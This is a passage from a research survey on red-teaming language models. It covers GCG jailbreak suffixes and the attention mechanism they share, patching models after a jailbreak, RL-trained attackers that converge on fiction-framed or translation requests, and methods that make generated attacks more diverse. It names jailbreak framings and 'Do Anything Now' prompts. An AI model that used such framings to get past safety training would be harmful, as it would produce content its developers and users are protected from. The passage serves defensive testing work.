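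*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) first averaged the attack success rate over several runs, then tested again with three random starts per image. The success rates rose, but the two kinds of network still compared the same way. The average measures how often a single run succeeds. The worst result over several starts is a better test of whether an adversarial example exists.

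*MemLoss* (2025) found that adding steps or restarts lowered accuracy only slightly, and concluded that the attack was close to its full strength. That conclusion is reasonable for that attack, but repeating an attack can't reveal errors it systematically misses. The paper's use of AutoAttack is better evidence, because AutoAttack combines four attacks with different weaknesses.

Attacks with the same name can also perform very differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of 102 attacks that scores each by how close it comes to the best results of all of them combined. On CIFAR-10, one attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Even a perfect score would only mean that an attack matched the best known results, which may fall short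 of the true worst case. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that conclusions in jailbreak research about which system is safer often rest on success rates that aren't comparable.

Using too few steps can distort results even more than using too few starts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 image networks with five restarts for each of two step sizes. One network, ViT-B/16, still classified 60.1% of images correctly after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. Another network's accuracy fell by only 2.0 points between 10 and 200 steps. A network's accuracy after 10 steps did not predict how much more it would lose by 200 (rank correlation −0.006).

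The short attack's progress on the images it failed to break was, however, a warning sign. We can measure the correct label's lead over its closest rival in units of the largest drop that the gradient at the original image predicts. Suppose image A starts with a lead of 3. A single large step removes 0.8 and the ten-step search removes a further 1.5, leaving 0.7. Image B starts with a lead of 1.5. The single step again removes 0.8, but the ten-step search removes nothing more, so B also ends at 0.7.

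Both images survive by the same margin, but A is the more worrying case because searching longer made a large difference. Huang and colleagues call the further drop "drift", and a network's median drift after 10 steps correlated strongly with its later losses (rank correlation 0.811). If a laboratory could run the long attack on only 11 of the 42 networks, choosing those with the most drift would catch 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points, compared with five if it chose by survival rate.

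Huang and colleagues also tested four networks trained to resist attacks, and these did no worse against 200 steps than against 10. This was not a demanding test of them, because the researchers had kept the allowed changes small enough for ordinary networks to survive the 10-step attack, and the four resistant networks started with much larger leads.

### Twelve hundred suffixes, one mechanism

A common way to search for jailbreaks is to use GCG to build a suffix, a string of tokens that follows a harmful request. Liao and Sun (2024) showed in *AmpleGCG* that keeping only the lowest-loss suffix discards many others that also succeed.

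Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimized for a single request. They tested the suffixes on 741 requests and had a classifier grade the replies from 0 to 1, counting grades of at least 0.65 as successes and grades between 0.35 and 0.65 as borderline. Because success depends on a cutoff, it is less clear-cut than a wrong label on an image, so a tester should check the reply before treating it as proof of a fault.

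Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60% (up to about 445). A tester with only one suffix could therefore greatly underestimate the problem.

The suffixes appear to work in much the same way inside the model, even though they look like unrelated gibberish. Language models move information between tokens through attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the reply. This made the jailbreaks fail almost every time, while blocking other paths from the suffix had much less effect. They also copied the output of attention at those formatting tokens from successful attempts into failed ones, and most of the failed attempts then succeeded.

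They next measured how strongly each suffix dominated the attention output at the last formatting token. Across 350 suffixes, this dominance had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which a suffix worked. The pattern held when they looked only at attempts the model refused, so dominance isn't merely a by-product of success.

A single suffix may therefore be enough to discover a mechanism that hundreds of very different-looking suffixes share, and for someone repairing the model, these may all be one fault. But one suffix won't show how powerful the mechanism can be, since another that uses it may work on many times as many requests. This is nearly the reverse of the image experiments by Mądry and colleagues, where one run gave a good estimate of the highest loss but revealed little about the other inputs that reached it. Measuring a suffix's dominance helps, but a correlation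 of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% (0.55²) of the variation in the ranking, so testers still need to try many suffixes.

The suffixes may share a mechanism partly because GCG produced all 1,200 of them with the same settings. Handwritten jailbreaks showed much less dominance and may work differently. Most of the analysis also covers one small model, with some checks on two others.

### When a developer blocks the exemplar

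Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak, and the developer trains the model until it refuses that exact prompt. The prompt still proves that the old version had a fault, but the developer's only evidence about the new version is one failed attempt. If the fault has many separate peaks, as in the image experiments, blocking one leaves the others in place.

Adversarial training is a more thorough repair. It attacks the network throughout training and trains it to answer correctly on the inputs the attacks find. After Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way, attacks from their 100,000 starting points reached much lower losses, so the training had lowered the loss peaks generally.

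A network can still contain a fault when the attack searches used to repair it no longer find errors. Zhou and colleagues attacked their networks during training with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and corrected the errors they found. The planted errors remained because another part of the training deliberately preserved them. Ordinary developers wouldn't preserve errors on purpose, but the experiment proves that such networks can exist. Correcting new errors also often brought old ones back, so they kept training on attacks from the previous 300 rounds. Developers have the same reason to retest old jailbreaks after every repair.

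A repair can also break the search without removing the fault. For example, if the repair makes an image classifier extremely confident, the gradient may vanish, causing the original attack to fail. A developer should run new searches on the repaired model, including some that optimize a different score, and plant a known fault to check that the searches can find it.

Repairing the mechanism that suffixes share avoids the need to block them one by one. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the formatting tokens. On about 1,500 jailbreak prompts per model, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1, while scores on general ability tests fell by about two points or less. This is much better evidence of a repair than successfully blocking one prompt, because the change wasn't tailored to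 any particular suffix. But the suffixes came from searches on the original models, so the test doesn't show how well the repaired models would withstand a new search aimed at them.

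## Why trained attackers repeat themselves

GCG has to run a new search for every suffix. A tester can instead train a language model to write attacks, then have it generate as many as she likes. Trained attackers often produce thousands of variations on a few ideas, so a large set of exemplars collected this way may not be varied. Narrowing is this loss of variety.

In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that their most successful trained attacker used the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions, as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A penalty kept the attacker from collapsing onto a single question, but most of its questions still shared one theme. An attacker trained with a heavier penalty drew fewer offensive replies than the first, though its questions were about as varied and provocative as those written by paid people.

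### How training rewards repetition

Many recent attackers learn through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attack against others written for the same goal. One pass works like this:

1. Give the attacker a harmful goal and have it write a group of attacks, say 16.
2. Send each attack to the target model, or defender. A judge, usually another model, decides whether the reply fulfills the goal. In the simplest version, a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.
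3. Compute each attack's advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group.
4. Adjust the attacker so that it becomes more likely to write attacks with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one.
5. Start again with the updated attacker.

The advantage of attack i is

A(i) = (r(i) − r̄) / σ

where r(i) is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. A lone success gets 3.87. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the attacker nothing. The formula ignores what the attacks contain, so the hundredth version of an old trick earns as much as a new trick that works equally well.

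Suppose an attacker starts out using two families of attacks equally often. One disguises the request as fiction and succeeds 40% of the time, while the other asks for a translation and succeeds 30% of the time. If each round of training multiplies each family's share by its success rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%, the ratio of fiction to translation grows by a factor of 4/3 per round. After ten rounds it is about 18 to 1, so fiction makes up about 95% of attacks. This is a simplification, since real training adjusts the probabilities of tokens, not of whole families of attacks.

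After thirty rounds, only one attack in 5,600 would be a translation. A batch of 1,500 attacks would usually contain none, and training can't reward an attack that the attacker never writes. According to *Active Attacks*, even methods designed to seek variety often settle on a few kinds of attack, because finding high-reward prompts discourages further exploration.

A family can also gain ground just because it is common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealized learner that chooses among fixed outcomes. They show that the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

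p(i) · a(i) − p(j) · a(j)

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose translations make up 50% of attacks and fiction 10%, with the same success rates as before, and the other 40% never work. The average success rate is 19%. The term for translation is 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055, and the term for fiction is only 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.021. Translation therefore pulls further ahead, although fiction works more often. With unlimited training fiction would eventually overtake it, but a real attacker may have stopped writing fiction by then.

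Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable even among outcomes with equal rewards, but this holds only if some other outcomes earn lower rewards. If every attack earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the shares would not change.

### An attacker that writes thrillers

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports narrowing in AdvGRPO, a system for training attackers and defenders with GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, was trained to attack OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with single messages. Its success rate on unfamiliar harmful goals rose from 23% to 79%, but it nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Its graded reward also depended on how well it wrote the prompt, so narrowing can occur even when the reward isn't based on success alone.

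A bonus for less predictable token choices, meant to restore variety, raised the average distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 84% to 73%. The attacker also began to mention documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but it still placed every request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A stronger bonus made the attacker's text incoherent. Another method kept unpredictability stable without a bonus, and left both variety and success unchanged. The same trick can be worded in many ways, so making tokens less predictable doesn't guarantee that the attacker will find new tricks.

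### Three runs with public models

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce this result. The attacker was again the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The attacker was updated twice in each round, and before each update it wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals. A classifier judged the defender's replies, and the attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. The defender then trained to refuse some of the successful attacks.

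After every update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other goals. A text encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, made it possible to measure how far apart these attacks were. Attack diversity retention (ADR) after u updates is

ADR(u) = Σ over goals b of d(b, u) / Σ over goals b of d(b, 0)

where d(b, u) is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of attacks on goal b. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread is gone.

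At the end of three runs with 24 attacker updates each, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. In two runs variety rose before it fell, with ADR reaching 1.41 after one update in one run and 1.66 after two in the other. Meanwhile, the share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original defender rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%.

The kinds of attack that worked also changed. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. An automatic labeler classified 63% of the 5,616 successes from the last three updates of the three runs as fiction or hypotheticals. Requests to put the content in another form, such as a translation or a list, fell from 65% of successes to 16%.

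Counting families can miss narrowing. In one run, fiction and hypotheticals made up 79% of successes after the last update. In another, they made up only 32% and three other families made up at least 17% each, yet ADR fell just as far. The attacks in that run had also become more alike. Removing near-copies wouldn't solve the problem, because most of the attacks still differed enough to pass Tava's cutoff.

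Two things make the size of the drop uncertain. First, Tava decided to end training after seeing low ADR in all three runs, and ADR can rise again after a fall. In one run it had risen from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. The final figures come from attacks generated after that decision, but by the same attackers and for the same goals. Second, the attacks grew longer during training, and the encoder tends to place long attacks closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, ADR was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so length explains part of the drop.

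### Six possible causes

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava looked for the cause of the narrowing in the records of those runs and three new ones. One used the same setup, one kept the defender fixed, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

| Possible cause | What Tava found |
|---|---|
| The defender learns to block most attacks, leaving few that work | Attacks narrowed even against a fixed defender |
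| Some attacks succeed more often, regardless of training | Attacks resembling earlier winners did better in every new run |
| Training makes winning attacks more common | Winners were more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates of the earlier runs |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | The selected attacks were about as varied as the rest |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | Attacks also narrowed in the run with only small updates |
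| The measure reacts to something else, such as length | Adjusting for length raised the final ADR by only 0.05 to 0.14 |

Attacks narrowed even against a fixed defender, which suggests that the defender's repeated blocking was not the main reason they narrowed. After 12 updates, ADR had fallen to 0.496 with the fixed defender, compared with 0.891 for the attacker trained alongside a changing one. After 24 updates, the values were close, at 0.519 and 0.552. Updating the defender therefore seems to delay narrowing without preventing it.

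How long it delays narrowing is less clear, because each version ran only once. The two versions had identical settings until the defender's first update, but their ADR already differed by 0.16 at that point. The 0.891 was also well above the values from the three earlier runs with the same setup, which were between 0.70 and 0.76 after 12 updates.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that a changing defender keeps attacks from narrowing. They had one model play both attacker and defender, and its attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacks on the fixed defender gradually converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. Tava's experiment also found narrowing against a fixed defender, and a comparison after only 12 updates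 would have suggested that a changing defender avoids it. However, each defender update in that experiment took only about 12 small steps, and a defender that adapts faster may preserve variety for longer.

According to Tava, narrowing probably starts between the judge's decision and the attacker's next attacks. The study matched each new attack to the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous iteration. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other new attacks. The advantage was about the same whether or not the defender had just changed, so training on success alone would keep pushing the attacker in the same direction.

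The advantage might reflect a real weakness in the defender, or it might come from the judge, a single classifier that may favor certain kinds of reply. The distances also depend on a single text encoder. The records fit the idea that each update makes the attacker more likely to repeat successful attacks, but Tava did not measure the probability of the same attacks before and after an update.

### A successful search can still narrow

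An attacker may narrow to one family of attacks because it is stuck at a local optimum or because that family succeeds most often. In the second case, the search has found the attacks that earn the most reward, and a new run from a different start may well end with the same family.

Penalizing the attacker for drifting from the original model helps only if the penalty is heavy enough. Suppose two families start out equally common, with success rates R₁ and R₂, and all attacks within a family work equally often. Training maximizes the average success rate minus β times the drift, measured as the average log-ratio between the attacker's new and original probabilities. The best possible ratio between the families' shares is then

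e^((R₁ − R₂) / β)

If two families of attacks succeed 40% and 30% of the time, a penalty weight β of 0.1 gives them shares of 73% and 27%, while a β of 0.02 gives the better family 99.3%. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version for models trained on problems with checkable answers. For any fixed penalty weight, a large enough gap between the best and second-best rewards pushes nearly all the probability onto one strategy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise argues that, under common settings, the distribution that training aims for is itself concentrated.

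An attacker can also settle on a few attacks even when the ideal result would be varied. If each attack either always works or never works, the best result under a weak penalty would keep all the working attacks in their original proportions, but a real model may be unable to represent that mixture exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a weak penalty will then push the model toward whichever version of itself succeeds most, and that version tends to produce only a few outputs.

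Tava's records suggest that attackers repeat themselves partly because the repeated attacks work better. Late in training, in the runs at the full learning rate, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 60% to 62% of the time, compared with 47% to 52% for other attacks. But an attacker that has used one opening for many updates may have become better at using it. Chance probably also matters, since the final share of fiction and hypotheticals varied from 32% to 79% across the three earlier runs, which had the same setup. If one family of attacks were clearly the best, we would expect these shares to be closer.

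### More successes, fewer discoveries

A success rate measures how often attacks work, but not how many different faults they reveal. In the two-family illustration, ten rounds of reweighting raise the overall success rate from 35% to 39.5%, while successful translation attacks fall from about one in 7 of all attacks to one in 63. A tester who reads only a few dozen of the trained attacker's outputs may never learn that translation attacks work, although they still succeed 30% of the time when tried.

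The problem gets worse once the developer repairs the first fault. Suppose she blocks the fiction family completely and tests the repaired model with the same attackers. The untrained attacker would still succeed 15% of the time, because half its attacks are translations. The trained one would succeed only 1.6% of the time, which could make the model look nearly safe. Further training against the repaired model might bring translations back, but only if the attacker still writes some of them.

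A weaker attacker can therefore reveal more kinds of failure. Few of the questions that Perez and colleagues generated using an attacker without special training provoked offensive replies, but they generated enough questions to find 18,444 failures. They clustered the questions that caused these failures and found several distinct problems. For example, the chatbot went along with questions about what it would do without rules or consequences, and it gave vulgar replies to questions about its most embarrassing moments.

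Narrow attacks may also limit what a defender learns. After Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender alongside their 14-billion-parameter attacker, the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. For "Do Anything Now" prompts, a well-known type of handwritten jailbreak, it fell by a smaller proportion, from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference, but they did not test this by training a defender against more varied attacks.

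Testers can recover some variety by keeping the attacks from every update instead of relying on the final attacker. In two of Tava's three runs, the attacks were more varied after one or two updates than before training or at the end. But few of those early attacks succeeded, so a tester would have to generate many more to find the same number of working exemplars.

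## Searching for many different exemplars

Rewarding an attacker only for success does not encourage it to find a second kind of attack once one kind works. To get variety, researchers change what the search rewards, which results it stores, or how often it samples each kind of prompt. They first need a rule for when two exemplars count as different, and the available rules often give conflicting results.

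### Four ways to compare two prompts

Suppose a chatbot sometimes answers English questions in French, and a tester wants to know what triggers this. Two of her prompts do:

- "Pretend you are a waiter in Paris and recommend a dessert."
- "Recommend a dessert to a waiter in Paris."

The two prompts have nearly the same wording. Seven of the eight words in the second prompt also occur in the first, as do five of its seven pairs of neighboring words. SelfBLEU, a common score for this kind of overlap, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the other texts in a set. A text encoder would probably also place the two prompts close together, since both are about desserts, waiters and Paris.

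Named categories separate them. On a typical list of attack styles, the first prompt is role play and the second is a straightforward request.

The tester could also compare what happens inside the model on the two prompts by blocking the information that comes from the word "Paris". If the model then answers both prompts in English, they share a mechanism, and one repair should fix both. If the first prompt still gets a French answer because playing a waiter is enough to cause it, she has found two faults.

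The best measure depends on what the exemplars are for. A developer who wants to repair a model cares most about mechanisms, and wording is a poor guide to those. The 1,200 gibberish suffixes for Gemma 2, for example, were worded differently but worked in much the same way. Comparing mechanisms requires access to the model's internals and a separate experiment, so the searches described below use measures that are easier to apply. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues for named categories, because prompts can be far apart in wording or embedding and still use the same strategy to cause the same kind of harm.

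### A bonus for novelty

The most direct way to get variety is to pay for it:

reward(x) = success(x) + λ · novelty(x)

Here λ sets how much novelty is worth compared with success. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained attackers this way:

1. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a classifier scores how toxic the reply is.
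2. The program compares the prompt with every prompt the attacker has written so far in training, both by wording and by embedding. Less similarity means a larger bonus.
3. The attacker's reward is the toxicity score plus the two novelty bonuses. It also includes a bonus for unpredictable token choices and a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language.
4. The program updates the attacker, adds the prompt to the record and starts again.

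The reward for a trick therefore falls as more examples of it enter the record. Hong and colleagues used the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as the attacker. Trained with the bonuses, it drew about as many toxic replies as an attacker trained without them, or more, and its prompts were more varied. Sampling tokens more randomly helped much less. The bonus for unpredictability alone did not change the overlap in wording. Some of the gain in variety was expected, because the evaluation measured wording and embeddings, which the bonuses also rewarded.

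They also attacked Llama 2 7B chat, a Meta model that had given no toxic replies on an earlier test, and found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier labeled toxic. The four replies they print are odd rather than toxic. One tells the user that a career in medicine isn't feasible for a language model, and the classifier gives it a 94% probability of being toxic. A search that rewards novelty can also find new mistakes by the classifier.

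The embedding bonus can also favor a paraphrase of an old prompt over a prompt on a new idea, because it shrinks as a prompt's total similarity to all earlier prompts grows. Suppose there are 100 earlier prompts. A paraphrase of one has a similarity of 0.99 to that prompt and 0.1 to each of the other 99, for a total of 10.9. A prompt on a new idea has a similarity of 0.15 to each of the 100, for a total of 15, so it gets a smaller bonus than the paraphrase. The wording bonus would catch a word-for-word copy but might miss a paraphrase.

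*TriPlay-RL* (2026) still uses both measures but compares each new attack only with earlier successes. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), embedding bonuses that depend on past prompts increase variety at first but work less well later in training. One plausible reason is that adding a prompt to a record of thousands hardly changes the total.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first use a language model to produce thousands of varied goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. The attacker then makes a sequence of attempts at each goal and sees its earlier attempts. From the second attempt on, it earns a novelty reward equal to one minus the new attempt's similarity to the closest earlier one. In the example above, the paraphrase would earn 0.01 and the new idea 0.85.

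They also try to measure novelty of style separately from novelty of topic. Two requests for a satirical opinion piece may have distant embeddings only because they name different targets. The program identifies the directions in the embeddings that reflect the goals and removes them before comparing attacks. Suppose embeddings have just two numbers, one for topic and one for style, and two attacks have embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is −0.28, so they look very different. Removing the topic number raises their similarity to 1.

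The rewards for success, novelty and the rest are multiplied together, so an attacker can't make up for neglecting one of them. A success score of 1.0 and a novelty score of 0.1 add up to the same total as two scores of 0.55, but the product is 0.10 for the first pair and about 0.30 for the second.

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, and trained each version three times. These are the averages for jailbreaks, with higher diversity scores meaning more varied attacks:

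| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Given varied goals, one attempt each | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, several attempts, overall novelty | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, several attempts, novelty of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

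Each of the last two attackers did best on the kind of diversity it was rewarded for. But the success rates come from a general classifier for unsafe content. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the target had done what the assigned goal called for, the attackers that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the single-attempt version. The attackers had mostly learned to provoke unsafe content of any kind, so the variety of the goals was largely lost. This problem didn't arise with prompt injections, where the only test of success was the question specific to each goal. In that setting, the attacker with the style reward succeeded 35% of the time, with a style diversity of 0.62.

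Beutel and colleagues also describe how attackers earn novelty rewards without finding anything new. An easy way is to pad an attack with irrelevant text, so the researchers added a penalty for length. The curiosity bonus improved the diversity scores, but its attacks looked fairly uniform when people read them.

### A diversity term in 2026

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested a diversity term in an attacker meant to handle goals it had not been trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 15 goals such as insults and profanity, then tested it on those and six unfamiliar ones, including malware and code that relies on nonexistent software packages. Much of the variety came from the instructions. For each goal, a larger model listed specific examples and ways to disguise the request, and each instruction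 combined one example with one disguise.

Without a diversity term, training raised the success rate of the version that did best in validation from 34% to 85% on familiar goals and from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar goals. Its successful attacks became slightly less varied.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set of the untrained model's attacks. In one configuration, this slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised it on unfamiliar ones, and made the successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's. With the settings that had worked best before, adding the diversity reward made training collapse, and the attacker then almost never succeeded, even on familiar goals. The researchers weighted success and diversity equally and lacked the computing power to try other weights, so a smaller diversity reward might have avoided the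 collapse.

The diversity term rewards new attacks for differing from the old ones, but not for differing from each other. An attacker could in principle earn the full reward with new attacks that were all alike. The measured variety suggests that this didn't happen in the successful configuration. But when the researchers read the attacks, they couldn't identify any features that the diversity term had added. The better results on unfamiliar goals are therefore stronger evidence of a useful change than the diversity scores are.

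### Keeping one winner per category

Quality-diversity search builds variety into what the program stores. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid in which each cell stands for a combination of categories and holds at most one entry. *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Create some starting entries, score them and put each in the cell that matches its categories.
2. Pick an entry at random and alter it.
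3. Score the new version and work out which cell it belongs in.
4. If that cell is empty, store the new version there. If not, keep whichever of the two scores higher.
5. Return to step 2.

In the example of the chatbot that answers in French, let the score be the share of replies in French. The grid has two topics, food and sport, and two styles, role play and plain question. The search starts with the prompt about pretending to be a waiter, which scores 0.6 and occupies the cell for food and role play. The next four rounds might go like this:

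| Entry altered | New prompt | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | Pretend to be a Tour de France commentator | Sport, role play | 0.7 | Fills an empty cell |
| Waiter | Ask which desserts Parisians like | Food, plain question | 0.1 | Fills an empty cell |
| Commentator | Pretend to be a cook who uses French names for dishes | Food, role play | 0.5 | Loses to the waiter |
| Desserts | Ask which cheeses come from Lyon | Food, plain question | 0.3 | Replaces the desserts |

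A search that kept only its best prompt would now have just the commentator. The grid has three prompts, including a weak one that shows that role play isn't necessary. Its coverage, the share of cells with an entry, is 75%, and its QD-score, the sum of the entries' scores, is 1.6.

The third round shows that a grid can miss differences between prompts. The cook prompt may work because of the French names for dishes, while the waiter prompt works because of Paris. The tester wants to know about this kind of difference, but the grid has no axis for it, so the search discards the cook prompt.

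*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to jailbreaks, with 100 cells that each pair one of ten kinds of harm with one of ten attack styles. The program first chooses a destination cell, favoring cells whose current entry is weak, and a language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit it. The program discards rewrites that stay too close to the original wording. Another model then compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the cell's current entry, and decides which reply is more unsafe. Comparing replies can distinguish a better prompt from a good one even when both would get the maximum numerical score.

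After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against each of two small Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Each cell had received an average of 20 attempts by then, so these figures are not the success rate of a single attempt. Two simpler versions did worse, one that wrote new prompts from scratch and one that altered stored prompts only within their own cells. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that a prompt that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another. This is useful to an attacker, but it also means that neighboring cells may hold versions of the same trick.

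Because the program chooses the cell in advance, it never checks whether a finished prompt has the intended style. Wang and colleagues check by having other models read each prompt and reply, then assign the attack to one of 154 cells, which combine 14 kinds of harm with 11 styles. They also train attackers instead of only rewriting prompts, and split the styles among four copies of GPT-2. Their program gives an attacker a cell to aim for, and the reward multiplies the harmfulness of the reply by the probabilities that the attack has the requested style and that the reply does the requested kind of harm. Every 400 training steps, the program reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets those it already produces most.

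The results for three target models include a method that samples attacks in proportion to their reward, which the next part explains. Each entry gives the QD-score, out of a possible 154, and the coverage:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Training to maximize reward | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
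| Sampling in proportion to reward | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

On Llama, the method's whole advantage comes from filling more cells. Its average score per filled cell is 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 for attackers trained to maximize reward. Much of the coverage also seems to come from naming the cell. Before any reinforcement learning, an attacker trained on examples labeled with their cells covered 75%, 83% and 82% of the grid on the three targets.

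The comparison favors the new method, because it is the only trained attacker that was rewarded for filling the same grid used to score every method. Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, and their method still came first by a wide margin, so the result probably doesn't depend on one judge's quirks. They leave to future work whether the attacks would also look varied on a grid with other axes.

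Rainbow Teaming filled its whole grid in the original study, but only 40% to 66% of a larger grid when run with other starting prompts and a judge that checks the labels. Several things changed at once, but one likely reason for the lower coverage is that prompts written for a particular style often don't have that style.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) train an attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximize the average reward. If prompt A has twice the reward of prompt B, the attacker should write A twice as often but still write B. The attacker is a generative flow network, a model trained in this way to build objects, here prompts, piece by piece.

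Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, R(x) the reward and Z the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The goal is p(x) = R(x)/Z, and training reduces the following error:

error(x) = (log [Z · p(x) / R(x)])²

Suppose there are only three prompts, with rewards of 4, 3 and 1. Z is the sum of the rewards, 8, so the right probabilities are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. If the attacker writes the best prompt 80% of the time, the error for that prompt is (log 1.6)², or 0.22, and training makes the prompt less common even though it is the most successful. Training for success alone would make it more common. In practice nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the program has to learn Z too.

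How much variety this produces depends on the reward. Lee and colleagues use

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · q(x)^(1/γ)

Here s(x) is the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigns to the target's replies, and q(x) is the probability that the original language model would have written the prompt. The constants β and γ control how much the reward differs between prompts. Suppose two prompts have the same q, but one has an s of 0.4 and the other 0.3. If β is 1, the attacker should write them 57% and 43% of the time. If β is 0.1, it should write the first about 95% of the time, which removes most of the variety.

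The second factor keeps the prompts readable, but it also favors prompts that the original model is likely to write. Lee and colleagues list three grammatical prompts that all score close to the maximum for toxicity. The original model is far more likely to write the shortest and simplest one, so its total reward is more than 10^24 times that of either of the others, and a perfect sampler would produce it that much more often. Long prompts as a group needn't be rare, because there are far more of them than short ones. But any particular long or unusual attack will hardly ever appear, even if it works well.

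Finding good values for β and γ is difficult, so Lee and colleagues add a second stage. They collect the first-stage prompts that pass minimum scores for toxicity and fluency, then train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, giving each prompt equal weight regardless of its score. This stage takes less than 5% of the training time.

In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, proportional sampling covered 74% to 80% of the grid, while maximizing reward covered 58% to 68%. Because neither method was rewarded for filling cells, these figures are fairer evidence of variety than the coverage of a method trained on the grid. Lee and colleagues also trained target models to refuse the attacks their method had found. Those models then resisted attacks from other trained attackers, which suggests that the attacks their method found overlapped with those the other methods could find.

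Proportional sampling doesn't solve the problem of discovering new kinds of attack. A program can learn a prompt's reward only after the prompt exists. *DiveR-CT* calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma, since the method doesn't reward looking for new kinds. Lee and colleagues sometimes make the sampling more random, and they reuse earlier finds, but all of these prompts still come from the attacker.

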